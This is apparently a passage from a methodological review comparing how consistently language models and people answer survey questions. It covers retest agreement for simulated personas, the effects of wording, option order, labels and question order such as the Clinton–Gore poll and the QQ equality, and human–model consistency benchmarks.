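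Plisiecki and colleagues kept the random sampling on purpose. Independent noise weakens the correlations between items, so any shared pattern that still appears is probably real. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in questionnaire scores, which noise alone could hardly produce. They interpret this dimension as a mixture of how readily a model claims inner experiences and how far it gives socially desirable answers. Much of the difference between models is therefore repeatable, but it isn't necessarily what the questionnaires were written to measure.

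If a researcher tests one model without a persona, there are no other respondents to compare it with, so percent agreement is the natural measure. The researcher also needs to report the number of answer options per question, because chance agreement falls from a half with two options to a fifth with five.

A researcher might instead correlate the model's answers in the first run with its answers in the second, across questions. This correlation is usually high because questions differ in their typical answers. Almost everyone agrees more strongly with "I try to be kind" than with "I start quarrels", so even two strangers' answers will correlate.

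### Simulated people and the people they imitate

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison with human retests. They recruited 1,052 American adults for a roughly two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer about their life stories and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

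For each participant, Park and colleagues gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person. In another setup, they also gave it the person's survey answers, except the ones it had to predict. The original simulations used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the latest version of the paper relies mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. To measure consistency, they ran the Claude simulations of 200 participants a second time with identical settings.

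| Measure | Simulated from interview | Simulated from interview and surveys | The same 200 people, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS questions, same answer | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Personality items, same answer | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games, same choice | 89% | 87% | 53% |
| Personality trait scores, correlation across people | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Economic games, correlation across people | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

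Real people changed one GSS answer in five, and their simulations changed about one in 20 or 25. People's consistency fell from 80% on the GSS to 58% on the personality items, and the scale probably explains much of the drop. The personality items have five options, so a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a different answer. The GSS questions have fewer options on average, and random guessing would match 35% of GSS answers. When the researchers combined the personality items into trait scores, much of the inconsistency cancelled out, and people's scores correlated at 0.88 across the two rounds.

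The simulations achieved their high correlations even though they differed less from one another than the real people did. In the games, the interview-based simulations' choices had less than half the spread of the participants'. With the same noise and a spread closer to the participants', the correlations would have been even higher. In the same study, a smaller model trained only on participants' demographic details gave everyone the same answer in all five games. If it repeated those answers, its agreement would be 100%, but its correlation would be undefined because the answers don't vary, so it helps to report both measures.

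The interview-based simulations also repeated many wrong answers. They matched the real person's answer on 69.4% of GSS questions, so they were wrong on about 31%. Since only about 4% of their answers changed on the second run, they must have given the same wrong answer both times on at least 26% or so of the questions. Real participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The older simulations gave very different results. When Park and colleagues reran GPT-4o for 100 participants, it repeated 79% of its GSS answers, while the participants themselves repeated 81%. That result alone would suggest that simulated people are about as inconsistent as real ones. Park and colleagues take the contrast to mean that consistency depends on the model. It may also depend on the prompt, because they had GPT-4o write several steps of reasoning about the options before each answer but gave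 Claude a minimal prompt. The written reasoning is also sampled, so it can vary between runs and lead to a different answer. In the persona study described earlier, GPT-5-mini was less consistent than either model, at 70.5%.

### Two human figures for the same traits

Park and colleagues give two figures for the retest reliability of people's personality scores, 0.95 and 0.88. The difference comes from what they correlated.

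The 0.88 is the usual kind of retest correlation. For one trait at a time, it measures whether the people who scored high the first time also scored high the second time. It covers the 200 people in the rerun, and the figure across all 1,052 participants was 0.86.

For the 0.95, the researchers correlated each person's five trait scores in the first wave with the same person's five scores in the second, then averaged the correlations across people. This measures whether the shape of a person's profile stays the same, but most people's profiles have a similar shape to begin with. Suppose one person scores 4, 4, 3, 4 and 2 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and another person scores 4, 5, 3, 4 and 3. Their profiles correlate at 0.80.

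The simulations built only from demographic details confirm that this measure is easy to score well on. Their profiles correlated with the real people's at 0.73, yet their average error was 0.65 points on the five-point scale, the same as guessing the sample average for every participant. The averaging method raises the figure a little further because it gives extra weight to correlations near 1. For example, it averages 0.70 and 0.98 to 0.92, while the ordinary mean is 0.84.

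The gap is much wider for the economic games. People's choices correlated at 0.90 across the five games within each person, but only at 0.44 across people within each game. Park and colleagues point out that knowing which games lead people to hand over larger amounts is largely enough to produce a high within-person correlation.

A fair comparison uses the same calculation for the simulations and the real people. Across people, the simulations' trait scores correlated at 0.98 and the real people's at 0.88. Within each person, the correlations were 0.95 for the real people and above 0.99 for the simulations. The simulations were more repeatable on both measures, but comparing their 0.98 across people with the real people's 0.95 within each person would make the gap look like 0.03 instead of 0.10.

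### Reliable and unreliable personas

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested many more models, though with fewer personas. They had each model fill in the questionnaires 20 times for the same 30 employee profiles and calculated the ICC of the scale scores. The results ran from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. Most models therefore reached the human reference of 0.78, as mentioned earlier. (The paper's text counts 23 out of 31, but its list of individual results has 22 out of 30, apparently because it leaves out one model with too few complete repeats.)

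The 0.78 is pooled from published retests of people other than the Lithuanian employees whose profiles the models received. An ICC rises as respondents differ more from one another, so the comparison is fair only if the 30 personas varied about as much as the people in those studies. The result is good evidence that most of the models produce stable scores for a given profile, but weaker evidence that they are more reliable than people.

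Personas can also be much less reliable than people, especially when researchers try to make them more varied. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) starts from a common complaint that simulated survey respondents' opinions fit together too neatly. In its tests, personas' views on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples. Researchers usually try to fix this by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or giving each persona a life story.

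These remedies weaken the correlations, but mostly by making the answers more random. Bang and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose answer probabilities researchers can read directly. They calculated reliability as the variance between the personas' average answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a persona. They compared this with the reliability of a panel of Americans who had answered 14 questions on political issues, most of them again ten days later. With the remedies, the model's reliability was 33 to 59% of the human level, and a simulated panel with two waves would show about twice as much opinion change as the real one. Some real changes of mind lowered the human figure, so the model's shortfall in reliability is, if anything, larger than these percentages imply.

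Noise in the answers lowers the correlations between opinions, which makes the personas seem to hold a more humanlike mixture of views when they are only answering less predictably. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.6 in the personas' true scores. If each answer has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation falls to 0.3.

Bang and colleagues showed this by sharpening the probabilities, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, until the personas were about as reliable as people. The neat correlations returned, and the personas in each party converged on that party's most typical answers. The distance between the simulated and human correlations rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54. On the same measure, two human samples differ by 1.10.

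The alternative is to give each persona lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and issues on which it disagrees with its party. After sharpening, these personas reached 95% of human reliability with an error of 1.68. The error is still well above the human floor, but the variety now persists when questions are repeated. For example, a persona that disagrees with its party about taxes will usually still disagree when asked again.

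*Beyond Persona Prompting* samples its synthetic respondents' answers instead of always taking the most likely one, because sampling supplies the item-specific variation found in human data. This approach is weak when respondents are asked the same question twice. Some of a person's quirks on a single item persist from one week to the next, but quirks produced by sampling don't carry over to the next draw.

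These findings are compatible with those of Park and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 was given a long interview and a prompt to imitate one person as faithfully as possible. The remedies tested on Qwen were meant to make answers less rigid for personas built from little more than demographics and party. Whether simulated respondents are more consistent than people therefore depends largely on the choices of the person who builds the simulation.

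### Whether a rerun is a retest

One objection to calling any of this test-retest reliability is that a rerun measures only the noise in generating the answer. *Beyond Persona Prompting* uses the name "generative (sampling) stability" instead.

Bang and colleagues use the term "test-retest", but their method provides a good argument against it. When the answer is a single token and the probabilities are available, a researcher can work out from one request how often two answers would match, so no second test is needed.

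On the other side, Lin counts consistency across repeated administrations as test-retest reliability, and the theory partly supports this. A rerun comes closer than any human retest to the brainwashed Mr. Brown, whose repeated answers define a true score. Survey researchers wait two weeks because they can't erase the first answer, not because they want two weeks of events to affect the second. The calculation from a single request also fails when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model may then bring up different points for and against on each run, somewhat as Zaller and Feldman's respondents did, and only repeated runs show how much the answer depends on those points.

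Park and colleagues' data suggest that real changes of mind explain little of why people do worse than their simulations. The objection would matter most if such changes did explain it. For 131 GSS questions, the researchers compared their two-week correlations with reliabilities that Hout and Hastings had estimated from three-wave panels, using a method that separates real change from error. The two-week correlations were higher on 108 questions and averaged 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the reliabilities. If real change had lowered the correlations much, they should have been below the reliabilities. Park and colleagues suspect that they were higher because some participants remembered their first answers or because participants answered online without an interviewer.

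They also divided the questions into thirds by how stable people's true scores had been over two years in the panels. Even on the most stable third, participants repeated only 81.7% of their answers after two weeks. Removing real change would therefore still leave people well below the 95% of the Claude simulations.

But the error in people's survey answers includes more than randomness. Someone who is tired, has just argued with a relative or reads a question carelessly may answer differently that day, and the three-wave method counts all of this as error. Asking a model again in a fresh session doesn't introduce this kind of variation. The simulations' 95% therefore shows that little randomness went into their answers, but not that the answers would stay the same in circumstances as varied as those in which people answer surveys.

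The objection is right that "test-retest reliability" is the wrong name, and the name can mislead readers when a paper prints a model's coefficient beside a human one as if both came from the same test. "Run-to-run agreement" would be clearer, reported with the temperature, model version and dates. A closer counterpart to a human retest would be to ask the same named model the same questions weeks apart, after different conversations. A low score on that test might mean only that the provider had changed the model without announcing it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė list a study of the same personas at different points in time as future work.

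## Effects of wording, answer options and question order

A retest repeats a question word for word, so it can't detect an error that the wording causes. If the wording makes people more likely to answer "yes", it does so both times. Survey researchers call it a response effect when a question's wording, answer options or position changes people's answers but not their opinions. Random errors mostly cancel out in a large sample, but a response effect shifts many people's answers in the same direction and so changes the overall result.

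Researchers measure response effects with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly divide a sample into halves and give each half a different version of the question. The two halves should hold similar opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the change in the question.

Donald Rugg reported a famous example of a wording effect in 1941. One group of Americans was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy. A comparable group was asked the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Among people with an opinion, 75% of the first group said the country should not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group said it should forbid them.

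Nobody in the experiment heard both versions, so we can't tell who would have changed their answer, or how many would have. The groups differed by 21 percentage points, so at least 21% of people must have been ready to contradict themselves. The true figure could be as high as 71%, if 46% opposed both allowing the speeches and forbidding them and another 25% favoured both. The share favouring both can't really have been that large, but the percentages alone don't rule it out.

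This makes human experiments hard to compare with studies of language models, which often count how many answers changed. A model that changes 30% of its answers, half in each direction, would show no net shift in a split-ballot experiment. Researchers can calculate both figures for a model by asking it the two versions in separate sessions. People who hear both versions, however, may notice the resemblance and try to be consistent.

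### Response effects in people

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Rugg's experiment in the 1970s and described it, with many others, in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. They still found a gap between "forbid" and "not allow", although the public had become much more tolerant of such speeches. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later suggested that people who don't care much either way say no to both questions, because allowing and forbidding both sound like taking a stand.

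People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence. In a study by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. These add up to 117%, so apparently at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

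Acquiescence can't explain Rugg's result. People who say yes to everything would say yes to both allowing and forbidding the speeches, which would make the public look more tolerant on the "allow" version. Rugg's respondents looked less tolerant on that version, so their reluctance to "forbid" must have outweighed any acquiescence.

The order of the answer options also affects responses. Schuman and Presser asked whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult to obtain, or stay as it is now. When "stay as it is now" came last, 41% chose it. When "more difficult to obtain" came last instead, with "stay as it is now" in the middle, 29% chose "stay as it is now" and the share choosing "more difficult to obtain" rose from 36% to 46%.

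In that experiment people favoured the last option. This recency effect is common when an interviewer reads the options aloud and the last one is freshest in memory. People who read a list themselves tend to favour the options near the top, a primacy effect. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found this when they showed people a printed list of 13 desirable qualities in a child and asked them to pick the most important. This is probably because people consider the first few options carefully and stop once they find one that is good enough.

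More people give a middle answer when the question offers one. Schuman and Presser found that the increase was typically 10 to 20 percentage points, and sometimes much larger. The additional people came from both sides, so the balance between the remaining answers usually changed little. Offering "don't know" likewise leads more people to choose it, as in the General Social Survey experiment described earlier. It also shows that some people give opinions on subjects they know little about. About 30% of people gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a law few could have heard of, but only about 10% did when the question explicitly let them say they had no opinion.

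In the 1980s, Krosnick and Schuman tested whether these effects come from people with weak opinions or none. They asked people how strongly they felt about an issue, how important it was to them and how certain they were. People with weaker attitudes were more likely to choose a middle option when one was offered, but they were generally no more susceptible to the other effects. For example, someone can hold a firm view about free speech and still find "forbid" too harsh a word.

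### The first systematic test on models

In a paper published in 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of whether language models show these effects. It had 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models from 2023, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The pairs covered five human response effects:

- "forbid" compared with "allow"
- acquiescence
- the order of the answer options
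- whether the question offered "don't know"
- whether the scale had a middle option

Some questions also included typos as a control. A few misspelled words do not change people's opinions, so they should not change the answers.

The models generally failed to behave like people, especially the ones trained with human feedback. Some models did shift in the human direction on some effects, but they also shifted when the only change was a typo. The typo control is the best part of the design. Suppose a model becomes more tolerant when "forbid" replaces "not allow", as people do. If a misspelling moves its answers about as far, the simpler explanation is that almost any change to the text moves them, rather than that the model is responding to the harsh tone of "forbid".

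Later papers have cited the study by Tjuatja and colleagues for opposite conclusions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites it as evidence that models lack human-like response biases, while Kang's *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) cites it as documenting them. The first description is closer to what the study found.

### Option order and labels in models

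Option order strongly affects models' answers, though not in the same direction for every model. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, with ten kinds of changes to the questions and answer options. All nine models favoured whichever option came last. In 2026 the team published a larger version with 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews, and Kang reports that almost all of those models had the same recency bias.

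The biases only partly resemble those of humans, although the paper's title calls them human-like. Models receive their questions as written text, but people who read written options tend to favour the first ones. The models' preference for the last option looks more like that of people listening to an interviewer. This may be a coincidence, since a model has the whole list available when it answers and does not rely on a fading memory of it.

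Other studies found the opposite bias. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs, and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. For example, models tended to choose the option labelled "A". In most surveys "A" is also the first option, so researchers have to vary the labels and the order separately to tell which one causes the bias.

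A label can matter because a model often answers by producing a single letter, and it may find some letters more probable than others regardless of what they stand for. Suppose a model favours "agree" over "disagree" by 2 to 1 on the meaning alone, and favours the letter A over B by 3 to 1. If the two preferences multiply, the results are:

| Labels | Odds of "agree" | Chance of "agree" |
|---|---|---|
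| A = agree, B = disagree | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| A = disagree, B = agree | 2 to 3 | 40% |

The model leans towards "agree" in both rows, but a researcher who used only the second set of labels would report that it disagrees. Averaging over both versions reduces this problem but has its own limits. Under greedy decoding, the model would always answer "agree" with the first set of labels and "disagree" with the second, so its retest reliability would be perfect with either set.

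Training can make models less sensitive to these features. A base language model only continues text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which produces an instruction-tuned model. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds using eight open models from four families. They presented each of 1,235 opinion questions with five reworded answer scales, six orders of the options and four ways of labelling them.

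The base models were very unstable. They favoured the first option, their answers changed with the labels, and they sometimes failed to answer in the required format. Sometimes a model took opposite sides on two versions of the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half and helped models treat differently worded scales as equivalent. When the order of the options varied at random, removing the labels made instruction-tuned models even more consistent, probably because they no longer had to match letters to answers.

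Kandlinger and colleagues treat their different scales as parallel forms. That is reasonable for changes in option order and for close paraphrases, but the scales also differed in their number of options, which can force a respondent to change their answer. Someone who picks the middle of five options has no middle option to pick if the next version has only four.

These results help explain why the models trained with human feedback responded particularly unlike people in the earlier study. Training a model to look past how a question is presented may weaken its reaction to the word "forbid" or to a missing middle option. This would make the model reason with fewer errors but imitate survey respondents less accurately.

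### Format changes and national differences

Researchers sometimes give models a survey of values and conclude that a model's opinions are closest to those of a particular country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether this conclusion holds when the format changes. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In one comparison they reversed the order of the four answer options. In another, the model replied with either the number of an option or its full text. They set the temperature to 0.

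They converted all answers to a 0-to-1 scale and compared the size of the shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. The shifts were often larger. Reversing the options could therefore move a model's answers further than the typical distance between a country and the average, which is a serious problem for claims that a model has American or Japanese values.

The figure of 0.114 that Khan and colleagues call a human baseline measures how much countries differ, not how stable each person's answers are. It is about a third of a step on a four-point scale, where one step is 0.33. Countries differ so little because each national figure averages the answers of many people, whose differences mostly cancel out. One person's answer can easily move a whole step between interviews. To find out whether models are more sensitive than people to option order, the researchers would have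 needed a split-ballot experiment in which half the people saw the options reversed.

The same paper shows how adding a middle option can change a model's results. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 10 lives in the United States or 10 in Nigeria, and inferred the models' values from their choices. Khan and colleagues repeated the evaluation but let the model say it was indifferent, and the main findings no longer held. People behave similarly when a survey adds a middle option, but the balance between their other answers usually stays about the same. If a model chooses the United States only because it has to choose something, the choice may reflect which option came first or had the label the model favours.

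### Question order and the Clinton–Gore poll

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton, then the president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore, the vice president. Half the sample heard about Clinton first and the other half heard about Gore first. Kang gives the share who said yes:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
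|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when the question about each man was asked first, but by only 3 when it was asked second. People seem to have judged the second politician partly by the standard they had just applied to the first.

Order effects can be larger when the first answer creates a sense of obligation. In a 1948 experiment, about 36% of Americans said the United States should let communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among people first asked whether a communist country should let American reporters in. After defending the rights of their own reporters, many people apparently felt they had to be fair to the other side.

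### A regularity in human order effects

In the Clinton–Gore poll, question order moved the individual ratings by 7 or 8 points but hardly changed how often people answered yes for one man and no for the other. This share was 22.1% among people asked about Clinton first and 22.5% among people asked about Gore first.

Zheng Wang and colleagues found that this holds to a close approximation in 72 data sets, most of them from national surveys. If A and B are two yes-or-no questions, the rule is:

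P(answers disagree, A first) = P(answers disagree, B first)

Researchers call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Wang and Jerome Busemeyer had predicted it from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, in which answering one question changes the respondent's state of mind before they answer the next. The model doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. The prediction has no numbers that researchers could adjust to fit the data, which makes its success impressive. Ordinary probability theory doesn't require the two sides of the equality to be equal, because they come from different groups of people.

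Kang proves that a much simpler process can also satisfy the equality. Suppose that with probability r a person just repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u be the share who say yes to A when it comes first, and v the same share for B. The answers can disagree only if the person doesn't repeat, so the chance of disagreement is:

(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

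Swapping u and v leaves this unchanged, so the order makes no difference. For Clinton and Gore, u is 0.50 and v is 0.68, and the part in square brackets comes to 0.50. To get the observed disagreement of about 22%, r must be about 0.56. The simple process then predicts that 58% would trust Gore and 60% would trust Clinton when each came second. The actual figures were 60% and 57%, quite close for a model with one adjustable number.

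But the process doesn't fit the wider data. It implies that order effects should be larger when u and v are further apart, because repeating an answer matters more if the two questions would otherwise get very different answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on human data and found a correlation of only 0.04. Something other than plain repetition must therefore produce the regularity in people, though this doesn't show that the quantum model is right.

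### Why a small model could not test the rule

The equality looks ideal for testing whether models share human order effects, because it concerns the structure of those effects and not just their size. Kang tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with 18 question pairs. Ten came from real surveys, including the Clinton–Gore pair.

For each pair of questions, Kang recorded the probabilities the model gave to answering yes and no to the first question. Kang then continued the conversation once with yes as the model's answer and once with no, and recorded the probabilities for the second question each time. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given that first answer gives the probability of every combination. Repeating these steps with the questions reversed gives the other side of the equality.

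The test did not work because the model usually put nearly all the probability on one answer. Kang classed its answers as saturated for 17 of the 18 pairs, meaning that one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult of a particular year hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way were still saturated.

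Suppose a model is certain that Clinton and Gore are both honest, whichever comes first. The chance that its two answers disagree is 0 in both orders, so it satisfies the equality trivially. If one answer flips when the order changes, that chance goes from 0 to 1 and the model fails by the largest possible margin. The human regularity describes a population in which some people say yes and others say no, and a single nearly certain model has no such mixture of opinions.

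The answer labels also affected the results. On the Clinton–Gore pair, the chance of disagreement differed between the two question orders by 0.56 when A stood for yes, and by 0.92 in the opposite direction when B stood for yes. In the human poll, the difference was 0.004. When Kang swapped the letters on the thirteen pairs that used A and B, whether the equality held changed for four of them.

Sampling the same model many times wouldn't solve the problem, because if it gives one answer with 99.9% probability, nearly all of 1,000 samples will be the same. Kang suggests that a set of personas or different models could be closer to a population. Researchers would still need to test each member separately, because some personas might disagree more often in one order and others in the reverse order. These differences could cancel out, so that the pooled data would pass the test even though hardly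 any persona passed individually.

### How a model's first answer affects its second

People who hear the Clinton question in a survey also answer it, so it is hard to tell whether the question or their answer affects the next answer. Researchers can separate the two in a model by writing its first answer for it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) did this with 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 things, asking, for example, whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. It compared conversations that were identical except that the model's first answer was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other, so any difference in the second answer must come from that word.

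Armstrong also looked at how this happens inside the models. At each token, a model computes lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Subtracting the numbers after "No" from the numbers after "Yes" gives a direction, which Armstrong interprets as the model's commitment to its first answer. Much of this direction was the same across topics. When Armstrong removed the shared part from the model's calculations, at most 17% of the effect on the second answer remained. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% in instruction-tuned models.

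The effect also depended on what the questions were about, as it does in people. If two questions had similar commitment directions, a "yes" to the first tended to shift the answer to the second towards "yes". The correlation between this similarity and the size of the shift ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models and was generally higher in larger ones.

Factors unrelated to the questions also affected the answers. When Armstrong pushed the base models' internal numbers towards "yes", the second answer moved the opposite way for at most 21% of questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the figure was 14 to 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 it was 96%, and changing only the system prompt could reverse how this model used its first answer. Kang tested this model, so the pilot's results may be a poor guide to other models even apart from the saturation.

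Question order can also distort a result that looks accurate on average. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans in an experiment on affordable housing. The human respondents supported a project less when it was an eighth of a mile from their home instead of two miles, and on a four-point scale their support fell 0.285 points further among home owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, with a difference of 0.242.

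However, each simulated respondent answered questions about both distances, and changing the order of the questions moved Qwen's estimate by 0.367 points, more than the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Assuming both orders are weighted equally, Qwen's estimated difference between owners and renters was about 0.06 when the nearby project came first and 0.43 when the distant one did. The average is close to the human figure, but neither order alone would have given a good estimate.

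### Reordering a personality test

Psychologists usually assume that the order of the items in a personality questionnaire matters little. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave open models the 71 items of two questionnaires in 250 random orders. The models had from one billion to more than 600 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the main runs, each model could see its earlier answers, and the temperature was 0.

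Reordering the items shifted the personality measurements by an average of 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 20% of the range. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4 points. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour.

That conclusion needs a human comparison. In the study by Park and colleagues described earlier, people gave the same answer to 58% of personality items two weeks apart. Even if every changed answer moved by only one point, a person's answers to an item would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 across occasions. The largest models may therefore vary no more than people do. If so, their variation does not by itself show that they lack the architecture for a personality.

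The causes are different, though. The people's moods and circumstances could change over the two weeks, while the models ran at temperature 0 and only the order of the items changed. A model could give almost identical answers on an ordinary retest and still produce a different personality profile if the items were reordered.

Showing models their earlier answers made smaller models more variable and larger ones more consistent. The larger models may be matching later answers to earlier ones, which would make their responses to a questionnaire look more coherent but leave the first few answers just as arbitrary.

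### Direction, size and trigger

Some models' answers shift in the same direction as people's on some questions, but not reliably. Researchers can usually predict whether people will favor the first or last option based on whether they hear the options or read them. Which option a model favors has varied with the model, its training and the option labels. In Armstrong's experiments, changing the general instructions could also reverse the influence of an earlier answer.

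The shifts in models' answers are often large, but few of these studies measured people and models in the same way. The clearest comparison of size comes from the study by Meyer and colleagues described earlier, where a tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for far more of the variation between models than between people.

Humans and models differ most in what triggers the shifts. Human response effects usually have an understandable connection to the question. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", and a question about American reporters brings up the issue of fairness to communist ones. Armstrong's results suggest that models can also react to meaning, but models react to typos and arbitrary letters too. So if a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount, that is weak evidence of a human-like cause unless the researcher has also tried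 changes that people would ignore.

How consistent a model appears depends partly on the questions it is asked. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) put value-laden questions to models in several languages and found that every model gave the same answer to some questions in every version, while the models disagreed on others. Testing a model on only a few questions could therefore make it look either very consistent or very inconsistent.

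Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. Armstrong's experiments, published in November 2026, also used older open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Several studies found that larger or instruction-tuned models were steadier, so the best current models may well be less sensitive to format. Their answers would then be easier to treat as reports of a settled view, but the models would be no better as stand-ins for survey respondents, who answer differently when a pollster says "forbid" instead of "allow".

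## Would people pass the consistency tests set for models?

A few researchers have given people and language models the same questions and compared how often each changed their answers. Large models usually did about as well as people, and sometimes better. But the scoring rules varied widely between studies, and one widely reported model failure was judged against a human score that nobody measured.

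### Rewordings and related questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to write thousands of questions about values, with several paraphrases of each. 81 people answered every paraphrase of a question on a controversial American topic, such as whether abortion should be legal. Another 84 people each answered several different questions on one such topic.

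Large models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were at least as consistent as people on both tests. The score ran from 0, for answers that never changed, to 0.46, for answers split evenly between support and opposition. On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 averaged 0.19.

The scoring favoured the models because people could answer only yes or no, while the researchers read the models' probabilities directly. If a person leans 55% towards "yes" on one version of a question and 45% on the next, and their answer changes from "yes" to "no", the pair gets an inconsistency score of 0.46. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45% scores close to 0. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated people's inconsistency for this reason, and the gap between people and models narrowed when they used a measure that counts only the most probable answer.

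Scoring by probabilities also favors models whose probabilities stay near 50%. A model that put 50% on "yes" for every question would get a perfect 0. This may be why base models scored as more consistent than instruction-tuned ones (0.12 for the base version of Llama 3), whereas Kandlinger and colleagues found base models very unstable.

The related questions weren't equivalent either. One asked whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and another asked whether people could misuse it if it were legal. A supporter of euthanasia can sensibly say yes to both, but the study counts the second "yes" as opposition. Some of the inconsistency in people's answers is therefore just a mixed view. (Llama 3 was also inconsistent on euthanasia and, like the human participants, very consistent on women's rights.)

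Another flaw probably made people seem more consistent than they were. Half of them finished the survey within two and a half minutes, so those who got five paraphrases in a row could easily notice the repetition and stick to their first answer. Since the errors biased the comparison in both directions, the safest reading is that large models were not clearly worse than people.

People also struggle when a small change in wording should change the answer. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone realizes that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, "colder" is the better answer, and people often miss it. People chose the better completion 71% of the time overall, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1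 and 87% for GPT-5.2.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. When a second group of 70 people saw some of the same items twice, the correctness of their first and second answers correlated at 0.60, and some people defended their wrong answers. Critics who cite this kind of failure as proof that models only match patterns would have to say the same about people, as Studdiford and Lupyan do.

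### A pass and a fail with the same score

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared people and models more carefully on rewording. It recruited 150 Americans and kept the 144 who passed two attention checks. They took three attitude tests, on sexism, racism and morality, and reworded versions of each. Seventeen models took the same tests five times.

A model passed if its consistency was not unusually low for a person. The cut-off was the standard one for outliers, the lower quartile of the human scores minus 1.5 times the interquartile range. This is very lenient because, if human scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 200 falls below it. A model can therefore pass while being less consistent than 99% of people. Llama 3.3 70B kept only 41% of its answers on the sexism test after the rewording and still passed. Only four models fell below the cut-off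 on any run, all on the racism test.

Most models fell well short of the near-perfect consistency that the study expected when answer options were reversed. But averaged over the 17 models and three tests, 62% of answers stayed the same after reversal, about the same as the 61% after rewording, which counted as a pass.

These averages combine models with different problems. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its sexism answers when the options were reversed, about what random choice among six options would give. It kept 98% when the only change was replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark, so the order of the options clearly mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% after either change. On the racism test, it kept 70% with the options reversed and 64% with the new punctuation. The models sampled their answers at their default temperatures, so much of Gemini's inconsistency may have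 been sampling noise.

### How people would do with reversed options

The study's 144 participants never saw the reversed options. The study based its standard on earlier research, which had found that reversing rating scales has little or no effect on people's responses.

That may be true of averages. Response-order effects in people can be large, as in the divorce question described earlier, but that question's options had no fixed order and interviewers read them aloud. On a written scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a respondent can find the same answer whichever end comes first.

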